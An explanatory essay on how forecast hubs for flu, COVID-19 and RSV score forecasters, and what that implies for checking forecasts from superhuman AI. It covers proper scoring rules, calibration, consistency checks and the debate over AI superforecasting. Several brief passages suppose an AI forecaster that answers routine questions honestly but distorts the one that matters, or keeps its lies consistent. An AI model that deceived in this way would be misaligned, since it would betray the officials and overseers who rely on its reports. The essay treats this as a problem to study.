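# What outbreak forecasting hubs teach about checking predictions from superhuman models

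## Forecast hubs and the problem of checking a better forecaster

A forecast hub is a public platform that collects forecasts of the same quantities from many teams, in one format and on one schedule, then scores and combines them. Health agencies and university groups run hubs for influenza, COVID-19 and other respiratory infections, and the oldest started in the 2013–14 flu season. Teams forecast, for example, how many flu patients hospitals in each US state will admit next week. When the actual numbers come in, anyone can see how accurate each team's forecasts were.

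That record has become useful for the question of how people can check forecasts from a superhuman AI. A forecaster is superhuman if its forecasts score better, over many outcomes, than those of the best people or the best combination of models that people have built. People often judge a forecast by comparing it with a better one, as a senior analyst does with a junior's, but no person can make a better forecast to compare with a superhuman forecaster's.

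Some work is hard to do but easy to check. Factoring a large number can take a long time, but anyone with a calculator can confirm the factors by multiplying them. A forecast of next month's hospital admissions cannot be checked against the outcome until next month, and even then the outcome only partly shows how good the forecast was. If a forecaster gave an event a 30% chance and it happened, 30% may still have been the right probability.

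"Checking" can also mean three different jobs, and people easily mistake evidence about one for evidence about another. The first is judging a single forecast before the outcome has happened. A hospital manager who reads that flu admissions may triple by the end of the month has to do this, because staffing must be decided now. The second, which hubs do, is judging a forecaster over many outcomes that are already known. This takes no forecasting skill, since a clerk with the data and the formula can score a model that no epidemiologist can match. The third is establishing that the forecaster honestly reports the probabilities its own information supports.

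A forecaster's good record helps the manager only if this week resembles the weeks in the record. It is even weaker evidence of honest reporting, because a forecaster could answer hundreds of routine questions honestly and distort the one answer that matters.

### A week at the flu hub

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs the oldest hub, FluSight. Its round of 10 December 2025 is instructive because it followed the usual procedure but turned out badly.

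Under the rules in CDC's *FluSight forecast hub*, new state-by-state data on hospital admissions for laboratory-confirmed flu come out each Wednesday, covering the period up to the previous Saturday. Teams have until 11 pm Eastern time that Wednesday to submit their forecasts. On 10 December, the newest data covered the week ending 6 December, and teams forecast the next four weeks, ending 13, 20 and 27 December and 3 January. They could submit forecasts for any of the 50 states, Washington DC, Puerto Rico and the country as a whole.

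Each entry is a quantile forecast, a set of values each paired with the probability that the outcome will fall below it. CDC's documentation includes part of one, from a University of Massachusetts model, for Alabama in the week ending 14 October 2023. The model gave a 2.5% probability of fewer than about 2 admissions, 5% of fewer than about 6, and 10% of fewer than about 10. In older flu contests, teams instead gave probabilities for fixed bins. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020) explain in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* that fixed bins were unsuitable for COVID-19 because counts varied too much between places and over time for anyone to choose sensible bins quickly. Teams therefore submitted 23 values per forecast to the US COVID-19 hub, from the 1% level to the 99% level. In that format, a team that covers all 53 places and four weeks submits 4,876 numbers.

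CDC adds its own deliberately simple forecast, a baseline model that uses last week's count as its middle estimate for every week ahead and puts a spread around it. If Ohio reported 200 admissions last week, the baseline's middle estimate is 200 for both next week and the week after. Without this baseline for comparison, a low error might mean a skilled team or a quiet season. Many models fail to beat even a baseline this simple. Mathis and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* that only 6 of 23 models outperformed it in 2021–22, and 12 of 18 did so the next season.

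CDC then combines the teams' forecasts into a single forecast, called an ensemble. It does this by taking the median across the models, according to its *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*. If three models' middle estimates are 9,000, 12,000 and 20,000 admissions, the ensemble's is 12,000, and it would still be 12,000 if the highest estimate were 90,000. The ensemble is the forecast CDC uses when it addresses the public.

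For the December round, 30 groups contributed 38 forecasts. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of December 10, 2025* (2025) reported an ensemble forecast of 5,400 to 26,800 flu hospital admissions nationally in the week ending 27 December. The first official count, in CDC's *Weekly US Influenza Surveillance Report*, was 33,301, but such counts are preliminary and often change as more hospitals report. CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026) later put the count for that week, the season's peak, at more than 40,000. Both counts were well above the forecast range.

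CDC noticed the problem quickly, and its *Flu Hospital Admissions as of January 7, 2026* (2026) included a new warning that forecasts had done worse in recent weeks, while admissions were rising, and that readers should treat the forecasts "with greater caution". The ensemble's range for the week ending 24 January was 18,100 to 64,300 admissions. Because such a warning is based on outcomes already observed, it can lower readers' trust in the next forecast, but it could not have helped the people who read the December one.

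CDC does the full scoring after the season, using the data as revised by then, so a team gains nothing by correctly predicting an incomplete first count. Its main measure is the weighted interval score (WIS), which adds the width of a forecast's ranges to penalties for outcomes outside them. CDC compares each model's WIS with the baseline's. To qualify, a model must have at least 75% of the possible forecasts submitted, which limits how often a team can skip difficult weeks. In 2025–26, 34 teams submitted 53 models, and 39 of the models qualified.

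The submissions stay in a public archive, so an outsider can recompute the scores without trusting the team or CDC's arithmetic. CDC's instructions for downloading the archive show a table of more than ten million rows.

### How the hubs grew

FluSight began as a competition in 2013, when CDC's "Predict the Influenza Season Challenge" invited academic and industry researchers to forecast the coming winter's flu season, according to CDC's *About Flu Forecasting*. CDC has worked with outside teams on flu forecasts ever since, except in 2020–21, when too little flu circulated for stable forecasts. In January 2016 the forecasts got a public website, which CDC's *Flu Activity Forecasting Website Launched* (2016) announced as a joint effort of federal and outside researchers.

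The hub's long record is not one continuous series, because its main target changed. For years the target was influenza-like illness, which means fever with a cough or sore throat, whatever the cause. Since 2021–22 it has been hospital admissions with laboratory-confirmed flu. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting*, which reviews the whole period, had to use one score for the illness seasons and another for the hospital seasons. It found that no single type of model did best throughout.

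In April 2020 CDC and the Reich Laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched a much larger hub, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts of cases, hospitalisations and deaths. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer et al., 2022) reports that more than 90 research groups contributed. Four models were forecasting deaths at the start of the study period, and an average of about 41 did so each week in the first ten months of 2021. The evaluation covers 556,050 predictions from 28 models, two of them naive, across 79 weeks and 55 locations. About two-thirds of the models beat the baseline.

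Europe also had a COVID-19 hub, and Sherratt and colleagues published an evaluation of its combined forecasts in 2023. That year the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control launched RespiCast, a hub for influenza-like illness and acute respiratory infection. It collects forecasts one to four weeks ahead for 26 countries (*Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators*, 2025). Its baseline, like those of the American hubs, carries the last observed value forward.

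In the United States, a hub for respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common cause of serious lung infection in infants and old people, now runs beside those for flu and COVID-19. *covid19 forecast hub* changed its rules to match FluSight's, and *rsv forecast hub* requires the same quantile format, hospital data, forecast horizons and Wednesday deadline. A team with a general method can therefore enter it for three diseases at once, which is a much broader test than a single flu season.

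### Intervals, coverage, calibration and the Brier score

A prediction interval is a range stated to contain the outcome with a given probability. Every quantile forecast contains several. If a model's value at the 2.5% level is 120 admissions and its value at the 97.5% level is 410, its 95% interval runs from 120 to 410. The values at the 25% and 75% levels give a narrower 50% interval.

One interval and one outcome are very little evidence of how good a forecaster is. Eleven months after the December miss, the same procedure produced a range of 8,300 to 34,400 admissions for the week ending 28 November 2026, according to CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026). Endemicity's *Influenza* (2026), a website that tracks CDC's data, puts the count at 17,955, well inside that range. These two results don't show that the ensemble improved between 2025 and 2026, since a sound 95% interval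 misses one time in twenty and a poor one still catches most outcomes in calm weeks.

The hubs measure coverage, the share of outcomes that fell inside a model's stated intervals. If a model issues 200 intervals at the 95% level, about 190 should contain the outcome. If only 150 do, its coverage is 75% and its intervals were too narrow. Bracher and colleagues found that the 80% intervals of two models from the 2016–17 flu season covered 88% and 100% of outcomes, so both models' intervals were too wide. The COVID-19 models' intervals were mostly too narrow. Cramer and colleagues report that, for three of these models, the 95% intervals contained fewer than half the outcomes or the 50% intervals contained fewer than 15%.

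An average over a season can hide a bad two weeks, even when admissions are at their peak and hospitals need the forecast most. According to CDC, coverage across the flu models in the 2023–24 season was lowest on 30 December, when admissions peaked.

Calibration, the wider idea behind coverage, is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gave a 20% chance on 50 occasions that a state's admissions would rise, they should have risen on about ten of them.

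Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. Suppose admissions rise in half of all weeks. A forecaster who gives a 50% chance of a rise every week is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell one week from another. A second forecaster gives a 90% chance in half the weeks and a 10% chance in the other half. If admissions rise in 90% of the first group and 10% of the second, this forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, and the forecasts are far more useful.

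The Brier score distinguishes the two forecasters. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. Over many weeks, the forecaster who always says 50% averages 0.25, and the one who sorts the weeks averages 0.09. The Brier score suits yes-or-no questions, but the hubs ask mainly for ranges of counts, so they rely on the WIS.

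Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets its best expected score by reporting what it believes. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, someone who believes that an event has a 70% chance and reports 70% can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 90% instead raises the expected score to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. Bracher and colleagues recommend proper scores because they give a forecaster no incentive to misreport its beliefs. But this works on a forecaster that only wants a good score, and we cannot tell from the scores whether a given forecaster has other goals.

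### Two kinds of AI forecaster

AI systems now make forecasts in two quite different ways. In one, a language-model agent takes a question about an event, such as whether a government will fall before June, searches for information, reasons in text and answers with a probability. The questions are largely separate from one another, and the Brier score is the natural measure of the agent's accuracy.

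Hubs mostly deal with the other sort, a program that forecasts a data series, and here the AI's job is to write that program. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün et al., 2025) describes Google's version, ERA (Empirical Research Assistance). A language model writes a forecasting program, the system scores it on past data, and the model then writes variations. A tree search, which keeps a branching record of all the versions, selects which ones to develop further. The starting points included established methods and models that teams had already submitted to the COVID-19 hub, and the system also tried recombining approaches. In the COVID-19 experiment, nine of the programs did worse than the hub's baseline, so selecting good programs matters as much as writing them.

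As of late 2026, the best language-model agents rival superforecasters, people with a record of exceptional accuracy in forecasting tournaments, and whether the agents are now better is disputed. Bracher and Funk (2026) note in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* that Google's outbreak-forecasting program topped the real-time leaderboards for all three diseases it entered in 2025–26.

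The difference affects what a person can check. A finished program doesn't change, so an epidemiologist can read it, rerun it on the same data, and alter the data to see how the forecast changes. It also forecasts the same kind of quantity hundreds of times a week, so its scoring record builds up quickly. An agent explains its answer in plain language, which is easier to read than code, but the explanation may not match how the agent produced the number. The questions it answers may also take months to resolve, and no two are quite alike.

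## Four views on what people can check

Researchers, professional forecasters and critics of AI disagree about how far people could check a forecaster that is better than they are. Some say people can judge it by outcomes, because anyone can compare a forecast with what happened. Others reply that a good record is weak evidence of how well a forecaster will predict rare, distant or new events, which are often the ones people most need to forecast. Some computer scientists look for faults in a forecaster's logic, which people can find without knowing the right answer. And some sceptics doubt that AI will ever forecast human affairs much better than trained people do, so they see little superhuman skill to check.

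### Outcomes settle the matter

The scientists who run forecast hubs can judge forecasters without being able to make the forecasts themselves, and the scoring gets no harder as the forecasters get better. This appeals to people worried about superhuman systems, because most other ways of checking an expert require some of the expert's knowledge.

The count is valid only if nobody sees the outcome early, drops the forecasts that went badly or rewords the question afterwards. The hubs' common questions, fixed deadlines and public archives guard against all three. Bracher and Funk argue that shared formats and schedules allow principled comparisons between methods, and that developers should test new methods on outcomes that haven't happened yet.

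For example, Bracher and Funk disputed the good results that Google's team reported from running its forecasting system on a past season. To make their case, they needed the team's data and a detailed reanalysis. When Google later entered a revised system in the live hubs, Bracher and Funk found its performance convincing. An outsider can also accept that result without understanding the program's code.

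The Forecasting Research Institute applies the same principle to language models through ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. The Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) describes two kinds of questions. Software generates "dataset questions" from public data series, such as economic statistics, share prices and records of armed conflict. "Market questions" come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, where people bet on events. A new system gets a preliminary rank once at least 225 of its dataset questions have resolved, usually about ten days after it enters. It joins the main ranking after 50 days.

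The institute admits to weaknesses in the comparison. Superforecasters last answered its questions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would do on today's questions, and that estimate gets less reliable with time. The rankings may also shift as more questions resolve. Its remedy is to add new kinds of question and a new round of superforecaster forecasts, which it planned for autumn 2026. People who trust outcomes tend to respond this way to doubts about a score, by collecting more and better scores.

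Scott Alexander suggests a harsher test in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. If AI forecasters disagree, he would trust the one that wins money from the others in prediction markets. This test also requires no skill from the onlooker.

### A good record may not cover the forecasts that matter most

All of this depends on an outcome arriving soon enough to be useful. Alexander asked an AI forecaster built by the company FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The forecast took five minutes, cost $8, and gave a probability of 7%. Nobody can score it for more than a decade, and perhaps not even then, because according to the AI, the country has no routine count of colds across the whole population.

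Warren Hatch, who heads Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects more broadly that "machines are backward looking by definition" when data are sparse and conditions are in flux, and he expects people to keep a role in those situations. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) quotes the remark, which he made to the *New York Times*.

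A score also measures only past performance. A model could forecast ordinary flu seasons very well for years and still fail in the first month of a pandemic, when officials would need it most. Even careful scoring beforehand would not have revealed the weakness.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) makes a similar complaint about ForecastBench, pointing out that the benchmark's market questions have included whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Anyone with a sports database or climate records has a good start on these, whereas Good Judgment's clients ask about new geopolitical situations and emerging risks. The Forecasting Research Institute, by contrast, says that ForecastBench's market questions often call for judgment about novel, one-off events.

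Good Judgment has a commercial interest in people staying ahead of machines, but readers can look at the questions and judge for themselves. Hatch's claim is harder to assess. Human forecasters also learn from the past, so it isn't obvious that they would cope better with something new. The company cites the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, when traders in futures markets swung towards expecting the US Federal Reserve to stop raising interest rates. Superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts, and they were right. But the company picked this one case after the fact, and it would take many more outcomes to show whether people have an advantage in unsettled times.

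Alexander found himself raising this kind of objection to AI forecasts he didn't like. He asked two AI forecasters how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on what data centres were doing. FutureSearch's system gave a probability of 1%, and one from another company, Preseen, gave 2.2%. Alexander's movement had recently put much of its money and energy into securing such a treaty. He decided that the question lay outside the range in which AI forecasters had proved themselves, and he remained hopeful.

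His reason was that AI experts had done better than superforecasters at predicting AI's progress in the past. Yet he conceded that it was "a bad look" to reject the forecasters the first time they challenged his worldview. Anyone can call an unwelcome forecast "outside the tested range", and nearly every important question is new in some respect. The objection is more credible if people say beforehand which kinds of question a track record covers, and stick to that when they dislike the answer.

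By November 2026 Alexander had turned the objection into a research programme. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, and that the remaining task is to learn how that success declines on other kinds. One kind is the conditional forecast, such as how a Democratic win at the next election would affect the chance of a stock market crash. If the Democrats lose, there is no outcome to check the forecast against.

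Causal questions are harder to check. Suppose the economy does badly after a Democratic win. Voters may have chosen the Democrats because the economy was already failing, so the result wouldn't show whether the win did any harm. To get round this, researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are using *Freeciv*, a computer game in which players build civilisations. The researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on from there many times to see what the change caused. However, an AI that forecasts the game well may still do badly on real economies.

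Alexander's other example is AI progress, which he says the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous math problems, by the end of the year, and AI did solve one. One such miss proves little, but repeated misses in the same direction are harder to attribute to chance.

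### People can test the logic without knowing the answer

Chess players have had superhuman engines for decades, and they can check an engine's overall strength more easily than its individual moves. Anyone can establish that an engine is stronger than the world champion by watching the two play. But if the engine gives up a bishop for no visible reason, even a grandmaster may be unable to tell whether the move is a mistake or the result of deeper calculation.

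In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) use this comparison to explain what people would face with superhuman models in general. A forecaster's season at a hub is like a long series of games, which people can score, and next week's forecast for Ohio is like one move. They propose checking whether the single answer fits with the forecaster's other answers instead of whether it is correct.

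In their football example, a forecaster gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup. It must then give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage, because a team can't win the tournament otherwise. If it gives 40%, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong. People can know this before the tournament starts and without knowing anything about the team, though they can't tell which forecast is wrong.

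Such tests could reach the forecasts that a track record doesn't cover, because people can ask about 2040 or a pandemic that has never happened as easily as about next week's seasonal flu. A highly skilled system can still fail these tests. Fluri and colleagues found that a superhuman chess engine sometimes gave very different evaluations of a position and its mirror image, even though a beginner can see that the two are equivalent.

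The tests might even help with honesty, which scores cannot establish. Fluri and colleagues suggest that consistency checks could expose a model that lies, assuming it is easier to be consistent when telling the truth. That assumption seems reasonable for people, who forget what they said, but less safe for a superhuman forecaster, which might be able to work out all the answers a false claim would require.

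A forecaster can also be consistent and wrong. One that doubled its estimates of flu admissions for every state and for the nation would not contradict itself. Fluri and colleagues point out that one contradiction proves something is wrong, but finding none doesn't show that a forecaster deserves trust. They also expect contradictions to become rarer as models improve, so testers may have to search for them deliberately.

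Forecasts from language-model agents come with reasons that people can also inspect. The explanation for the 7% forecast from FutureSearch's system was that more than 200 viruses cause colds, the project trying to end them has a tight timeline, and people would probably be reluctant to use a nasal spray regularly against a mild illness. The system cited 212 sources, and a patient reader could check whether they support the explanation without being able to tell whether 7% was a better forecast than 12%.

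A forecaster's reasons can also reveal how it earned its score. Good Judgment describes a test in which the *Financial Times* compared an AI system's forecasts of Federal Reserve decisions with the market's. The AI did about as well as the market, and for the April 2026 decision it wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Someone who wanted to use the AI on a question no market covers would learn more from that admission than from its accuracy. But an agent's stated reasons may not be its real ones, so a reader learns less from finding no mistake in them than from finding one.

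### There may be little superhuman skill to check

Unlike everyone discussed so far, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, doubt that AI could become a much better forecaster than any person. They are computer scientists who expect AI to change society slowly, as electricity did, and their essay makes predictions that could show whether they are right.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that chess has misled people. Computers dominate chess because it rewards fast calculation, which people are bad at, and few real tasks depend so heavily on speed. In many other areas, they argue, performance is limited by "irreducible error", which nobody can avoid because the events themselves are partly random, and people are already close to that limit. They include forecasting among these areas and predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical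 events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools.

If they are right, people can keep checking forecasts in the ordinary way, by having a trained team make its own forecast and compare it with the AI's. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly conclude that AI systems in general are much easier to control if they are no more capable than people assisted by AI.

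To see how such a limit works, suppose that, given everything anyone could know today, a government has a 30% chance of falling by June. A perfect forecaster says 30% and can expect a Brier score of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A good human forecaster who says 35% can expect 0.2125. The perfect forecaster's advantage is only 0.0025, and nearly all of the human's expected error comes from uncertainty that no forecaster could remove today.

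*Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (2026) puts the argument in terms of entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Write H(Y) for the uncertainty about an outcome Y when a forecaster knows only how often each result usually occurs, and H(Y | I) for the uncertainty that remains once the forecaster has the available information I. The difference is the outcome's forecastability, F:

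F = H(Y) − H(Y | I)

If F is close to zero, even the best possible forecast hardly improves on the usual frequencies, and a more complex model cannot help. A result called Fano's inequality turns this into a minimum error rate. If the outcome can take M values and entropy is in bits, then whatever method a forecaster uses,

probability of naming the wrong outcome ≥ (H(Y) − F − 1) / log₂ M

With 16 equally likely outcomes, H(Y) is 4 bits. If today's information removes one bit of uncertainty, the minimum error rate is (4 − 1 − 1) / 4, so every forecaster will name the wrong outcome at least half the time.

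The mathematics proves that a floor exists, but not that people have reached it. The floor also depends on I, the information. Yan and Rahal (2024) make this point in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* and warn against declaring things unpredictable too early. Uncertainty that looks like chance may be ignorance that better data could remove. An AI that reads every local news report in a country has more information than a team of ten people.

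Daniel Reeves, a co-author of a 2010 study of prediction markets, offers evidence that the floor on forecasting error is close. The markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% to 6% on sports results and box-office takings. Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026) that sport is a special case, because leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep teams evenly matched. The best team in a league might still lose to the worst one time in ten, but forecasters can put the chance that the United States will bomb Canada next month below 10%. He adds that even in sport, the markets' gain was half as large as the gain from knowing which teams were playing and how good they were.

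Both sides accept that forecasting accuracy has a limit somewhere above the best people and below perfection, but they disagree about where. Alexander makes rough estimates, partly by analogy with chess, where engines first beat the champion narrowly and then kept improving for decades. He estimates that when a prediction market gives a 50% chance to an event that later happens, the best possible AI would on average give it between 54% and 62%. He calls this napkin maths, but he puts the odds at about 70 to 30 that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters.

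Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction concerns geopolitics, so a flu model's success doesn't refute it. But in outlining their earlier book, *AI Snake Oil*, they also argued that the steady progress in weather forecasting cannot carry over to pandemics. They admit that their prediction is imprecise, because they haven't settled how much to allow for known human weaknesses such as poor calibration. It is therefore unclear whether an AI that beat people only by being better calibrated would count against the prediction.

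In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* (2026), Reeves objects to Alexander's trust in the trend of AI progress. He also thinks that proof of a forecasting limit near the human level would support Narayanan and Kapoor's wider case less than Alexander says it would.

### Where the views meet and where they part

These views are largely compatible. Good Judgment criticizes ForecastBench, but it wants a live contest between people and AI, with questions from real decision-makers, a range of time horizons and forecasts on an open dashboard. Such a contest would be close to a forecast hub. Good Judgment and the Forecasting Research Institute both accept that scoring works, but they disagree about which questions to score and against whom.

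Testing a forecaster's logic is also compatible with scoring. An epidemiologist could rank a model first for its record over the season and still reject this week's forecast because it gives admissions a 30% chance of passing 20,000 and a 40% chance of passing 25,000. Narayanan and Kapoor's view is harder to reconcile with the others, since they deny that AI will far outperform the best people. But most people who use forecasts are not the best forecasters. A hospital manager can't forecast as well as a trained team, and has as much difficulty judging the team's forecasts as judging an AI's.

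Seven questions still divide them:

1. Does a good score mean a good forecast? Anyone who relies on outcomes needs the answer to be yes, at least over many forecasts. But a score reduces each forecast to one number, and a hospital may care most about errors that the score hardly penalises.
2. Can people test a forecaster on the past? Bracher and Funk prefer live tests, which are slow. If tests on old data were trustworthy, developers could add past pandemics to a forecaster's record and answer part of Hatch's objection.
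3. How many forecasts does it take to establish a lead? If people are already near the limit, any AI's lead will be small and hard to tell from luck. One respondent whom Good Judgment quotes adds that, with enough AI systems taking the test, one will eventually beat the superforecasters' mark by chance.
4. Can other models serve as a check? Alexander compared FutureSearch's 7% for the common cold with 8.8% from Preseen's system and 5% to 10% from a human superforecaster. Their agreement is reassuring only if they wouldn't all make the same mistake.
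5. Does a track record hold when conditions change? Hatch expects machines to do badly then. Hub scientists can look at what happened to their models when new variants arrived.
6. What if the forecast changes the outcome? If a warning of a surge persuades people to get vaccinated, the surge may never come, and a sound warning will score badly. Fluri and colleagues concede that their tests, as they stand, don't suit such forecasts either.
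7. What can people check before they know the outcome? Those who rely on scores can offer the hospital manager only the forecaster's past record. Tests of logic can catch some errors in this week's forecast, but they can't confirm that it is right.

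## Does a good score mean a good forecast?

A forecaster can improve its score under a badly designed scoring rule by submitting something other than its real forecast. Proper scoring rules prevent this, at least for a forecaster that cares only about its expected score. But someone still has to decide how much each kind of error should count, and that decision can change which of two forecasters ranks higher.

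### Why honesty pays under a proper score

A proper scoring rule is strictly proper if every report other than the forecaster's actual belief has a worse expected score. A little algebra shows that the Brier score meets this standard. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p, and reports r. If the event happens, the score is (1 − r)², and if it doesn't, the score is r². The expected score is therefore

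p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on r. The term before it is zero when r equals p and positive otherwise, so reporting p gives the lowest expected score. The proof assumes that the reported forecast doesn't change p, an assumption that can fail when people act on the forecast.

The formula also shows that a false report worsens the expected score by the square of the exaggeration. Someone who believes 70% and reports 72% adds only 0.02² = 0.0004, so small exaggerations carry almost no penalty.

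Some scoring rules look sensible but aren't proper. *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks* describes one that gives a method a score equal to the probability it assigned to what happened. A forecaster who believes an outbreak has a 70% chance, and reports 70%, can expect 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 points. Claiming to be certain raises the expected score to 0.7. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out a related fault in plain accuracy, the share of events that a forecaster called correctly. Accuracy gives the same credit for 51% as for 99%, so forecasters have no reason to report the one they believe.

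### How the hubs score a range

The hubs need a score for ranges of counts, and the WIS builds one from single intervals. Take an interval that runs from l to u, and let α be the share of outcomes it should miss, which is 0.05 for a 95% interval. If the outcome is y, the interval score is

IS = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from y to the nearest end, if y is outside)

Lower scores are better. A 95% interval gets one point for each hospital admission between its lower and upper ends, plus 40 points for each admission by which the outcome falls outside it. For a 50% interval, the penalty for missing the outcome is only 4 points per admission.

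With these penalties, forecasters can expect their best score when they report what they believe. Suppose a forecaster is deciding whether to raise the top of a 95% interval by one admission. The extra width always adds one point to the penalty, but it avoids 40 points if the outcome is above the old top. Raising the top is worthwhile as long as the chance of a higher outcome exceeds 1 in 40, or 2.5%. The forecaster should stop at the value that has a 2.5% chance of being exceeded, which is where an honest 95% interval ends.

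The WIS combines K such intervals with the median forecast, m:

WIS = [½ × |y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) × ISₖ] / (K + ½)

The sum runs over all the intervals. Multiplying each interval's score by αₖ/2 cancels the 2/α in its penalty, so missing by one admission adds the same penalty for every interval, while width counts for less in the wider intervals. Bracher and colleagues chose these weights because, with many evenly spaced intervals, they bring the WIS close to the continuous ranked probability score, an established measure of the distance between a full forecast distribution and the outcome. If a forecaster gives only a median, the WIS is the size of the median's error. The COVID-19 hub's 23 values supply 11 intervals and a median.

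A WIS splits into three parts: interval width, penalties for overprediction and penalties for underprediction. The median's error counts toward one of the two penalties. Two models with the same total may therefore have different faults, one with ranges too wide to be helpful and the other with forecasts that are consistently too low.

Suppose forecasters A and B both give a median of 100 admissions. A's 50% interval is 90–110 and its 95% interval is 70–140. B is less sure, and its intervals are 80–125 and 50–180. There are 105 admissions in a calm week and 150 in a surge.

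| Forecaster and outcome | Width | Underprediction | WIS |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A, 105 admissions | 2.7 | 1.0 | 3.7 |
| B, 105 admissions | 5.8 | 1.0 | 6.8 |
| A, 150 admissions | 2.7 | 30.0 | 32.7 |
| B, 150 admissions | 5.8 | 20.0 | 25.8 |

In a surge, A's median is 50 too low, and half of that error, 25, counts toward the score. The 50% interval is 20 wide and misses by 40, so its interval score is 20 + 4 × 40 = 180, which its weight of 0.25 reduces to 45. The 95% interval is 70 wide and misses by 10, so its interval score is 70 + 40 × 10 = 470, which its weight of 0.025 reduces to 11.75. The three contributions add up to 81.75, and dividing by 2.5 gives A's score of 32.7.

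A scores 3.1 points better than B in a calm week and 6.9 points worse in a surge week, so A has the better average unless surges come in more than about 31% of weeks. In a 30-week season with nine surge weeks, A ranks first with an average of 12.4 to B's 12.5 (lower is better). A tenth surge week reverses the ranking, with B at 13.1 and A at 13.4, even though neither forecaster has changed anything.

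A better score also doesn't show that a forecaster's ranges contain the outcome as often as they should. If surges come in 20% of weeks, A scores better than B, averaging 9.5 to B's 10.6, but A's 95% interval contains only 80% of outcomes. A proper score guarantees only that a forecaster who knew the true odds would expect to beat both, not that the better of two flawed forecasters is well calibrated. CDC therefore reports coverage next to the WIS. In the 2023–24 season, it found that models with high coverage often, but not always, had the best WIS.

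### Comparing scores with a baseline

A WIS of 30 might be excellent for California in January and terrible for Vermont in October. The hubs therefore use relative WIS, which is a model's score divided by a reference model's, usually the baseline's. A relative WIS of 0.8 means a score 20% lower than the reference model's.

Missing forecasts complicate the division, because a team that skipped the hardest weeks would look better than it was. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) describe a common solution in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*. For every pair of models, evaluators divide one model's score by the other's, using only the forecasts that both models made. They then take the geometric mean of each model's ratios. Dividing by another model's score makes the result technically improper, but Bosse and colleagues say that forecasters generally regard this as harmless.

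Comparing a model with the baseline also guards against crediting it with skill when it only repeats recent values. *Multi-model approach to understand and predict past and future dengue epidemic dynamics* warns that such a model can get a fairly good WIS, because big changes are rare over a few weeks. Its forecasts give health officials little new information.

### The dispute over neighbouring bins

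FluSight once used a score that rewarded dishonest forecasts. In its older contests, forecasters gave probabilities to bins, such as the possible weeks for the season's peak. The standard score for these forecasts, the log score, is strictly proper. It is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the correct bin, so a perfect score is zero and lower scores are worse.

FluSight's version was more lenient. Early rules in CDC's *Forecast Evaluation* also counted the probabilities in the two neighbouring bins. Later rules counted probabilities for weeks within one week of the correct one, and for flu-like illness rates within half a percentage point of the correct rate. The organisers wanted to measure "accuracy of practical significance", since an official may not care whether the peak comes in week 4 or week 5. The wider target also made scores less sensitive to later corrections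 in the data.

*An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score* (Bracher, 2019) showed how a forecaster could exploit this. Suppose you believe the peak is equally likely in weeks 3, 4 and 5. If you report that belief, your expected score is −0.270. If you instead claim to be certain of week 4, you score zero, the best possible score, whichever of the three weeks turns out to be the peak, because weeks 3 and 5 are neighbours of week 4.

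A forecaster can also expect to score best by ruling out the peak week they think most likely. In another of Bracher's examples, the forecaster thinks the peak has a one-in-three chance of coming in week 4 and a one-in-six chance of coming in each of weeks 2, 3, 5 and 6. Reporting those probabilities gives an expected score of −0.637. Putting half the probability on week 3 and half on week 5 raises it to −0.462, the highest possible, but readers would conclude that the peak can't come in week 4.

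Bracher then applied the method to real national forecasts that Los Alamos National Laboratory had submitted in 2016–17. The altered forecasts scored better on all seven targets. For illness one week ahead, the average score rose from −0.30 to −0.19, but the altered forecasts had spikes and gaps that would have made them nearly useless to a health official.

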